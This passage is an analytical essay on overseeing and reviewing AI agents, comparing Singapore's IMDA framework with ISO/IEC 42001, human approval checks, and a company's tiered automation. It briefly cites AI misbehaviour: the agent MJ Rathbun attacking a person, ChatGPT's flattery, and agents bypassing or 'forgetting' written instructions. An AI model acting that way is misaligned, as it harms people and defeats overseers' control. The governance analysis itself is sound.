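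An agent should need a person's approval for actions that are irreversible, high-stakes or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. After release, the organisation should log what the agent does, keep testing it and set alerts. The most serious alerts may stop the agent until a person has reviewed the problem. The organisation should also have a procedure for taking a malfunctioning agent offline.

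In the January version, IMDA told organisations to keep testing for drift but did not list the changes that should lead to a fresh review. It added a list in version 1.5, published in May. The list includes a new model, modified tools, a different business setting, worse or abnormal behaviour, and new legal requirements. A new model may need a full review, while a minor change, such as refining the agent's written instructions, may need only a light one.

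This sorting may give too little weight to instructions. A few combative lines in MJ Rathbun's personality file probably contributed to its attack on Scott Shambaugh, and OpenAI's first response to ChatGPT's flattery was to change the model's standing instructions. The list also leaves out an agent's stored memory. An agent that picked up a bad habit from its own notes might not be reviewed until its behaviour had visibly worsened.

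### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks about change

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI rather than the safety of a particular system. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, which they cannot do with Singapore's framework. The organisation must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur, and must reassess the system's effects on people and society on a similar schedule. It sets the intervals itself and judges which changes are significant.

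| Question | Singapore's framework, version 1.5 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a fresh assessment? | A change in the model, tools, setting or legal rules, or abnormal behaviour | A planned date or a significant change |
| Who must notice? | Mainly product teams, with reports from users | Whoever the organisation assigns |
| Who can withdraw the system? | No particular person, though there should be a procedure | Whoever the organisation gives the authority |

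Reviews on planned dates help catch slow drift, which may never include a change that looks significant. But these reviews and AIUC-1's quarterly tests are too infrequent on their own for a system that changes every few hours, as Composer did. A company therefore needs to review its system both on planned dates and after significant changes. It should also compare the current version with the one it originally assessed, as the FDA recommends for medical devices.

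One of IMDA's case studies gives a good answer to who must notice changes to the underlying model. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, the team that built an agent system for drafting reports watches for these changes so that its users do not have to. The team may still depend on its supplier to announce them. IMDA advises organisations to demand disclosure from suppliers and to consider alternatives if a product lacks the necessary controls, but its framework is voluntary and written for deployers, so it cannot oblige a supplier to agree.

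Both documents are weakest on withdrawing a system from use. An engineer who finds a fault outside working hours needs to know whether they may switch off a system that earns the company money. An organisation could follow either document and still leave this unclear, because neither requires it to name someone with that power.

### Does this put the burden back on people?

Critics can object that such standards rely on people to catch the errors they are bad at catching. Matthias made a related point about the lung cancer software, arguing that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have a human expert to check it. Parts of Singapore's framework are open to this objection, such as its suggestion that organisations might ask users to double-check all the information an agent provides.

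IMDA recognises that people cannot continuously oversee every agent and that they tire of approving requests. Version 1.5 recommends checking the overseers by measuring how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that someone is approving everything without thinking, but the rate alone is poor evidence. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects 1% of all requests. A reviewer who rejects 1% at random without reading any has the same rejection rate but stops only about 1% of the dangerous requests. An organisation can tell these reviewers apart by planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

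Asking users for fewer approvals creates another problem when the agent changes. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, a user's permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project, which spares the user repeated questions. But the permission could still apply after the agent has changed from the version the user had learned to trust, unless CodeBuddy's separate monitoring flags the command as suspicious.

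The best answer to the objection is to rely less on human attention. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions that an agent may ignore, and recommends refusing an action by default if the person who should approve it cannot be reached. For OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, it advises enforcing approvals through the system, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction. It also warns against leaving such an agent unsupervised for long periods. MJ Rathbun's operator did not enforce approvals through the system and left the agent unsupervised for long periods.

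People can then concentrate on fewer decisions. Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its own IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a designated reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the solution. People handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes, without the agent. This also answers Matthias's point about human experts, since the agent is useful even though people check or do 40% of the work.

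The arrangement depends on sorting the requests correctly. If Dayos replaced the agent's model the day after an audit, two weeks might pass before anyone reviewed the agent's automatic decisions. Dayos accepts such delays because it considers every action in the automatic group reversible. But that group includes requests for access to company systems. Dayos can withdraw access that its agent granted by mistake, but this doesn't undo the disclosure of anything the person has already read.
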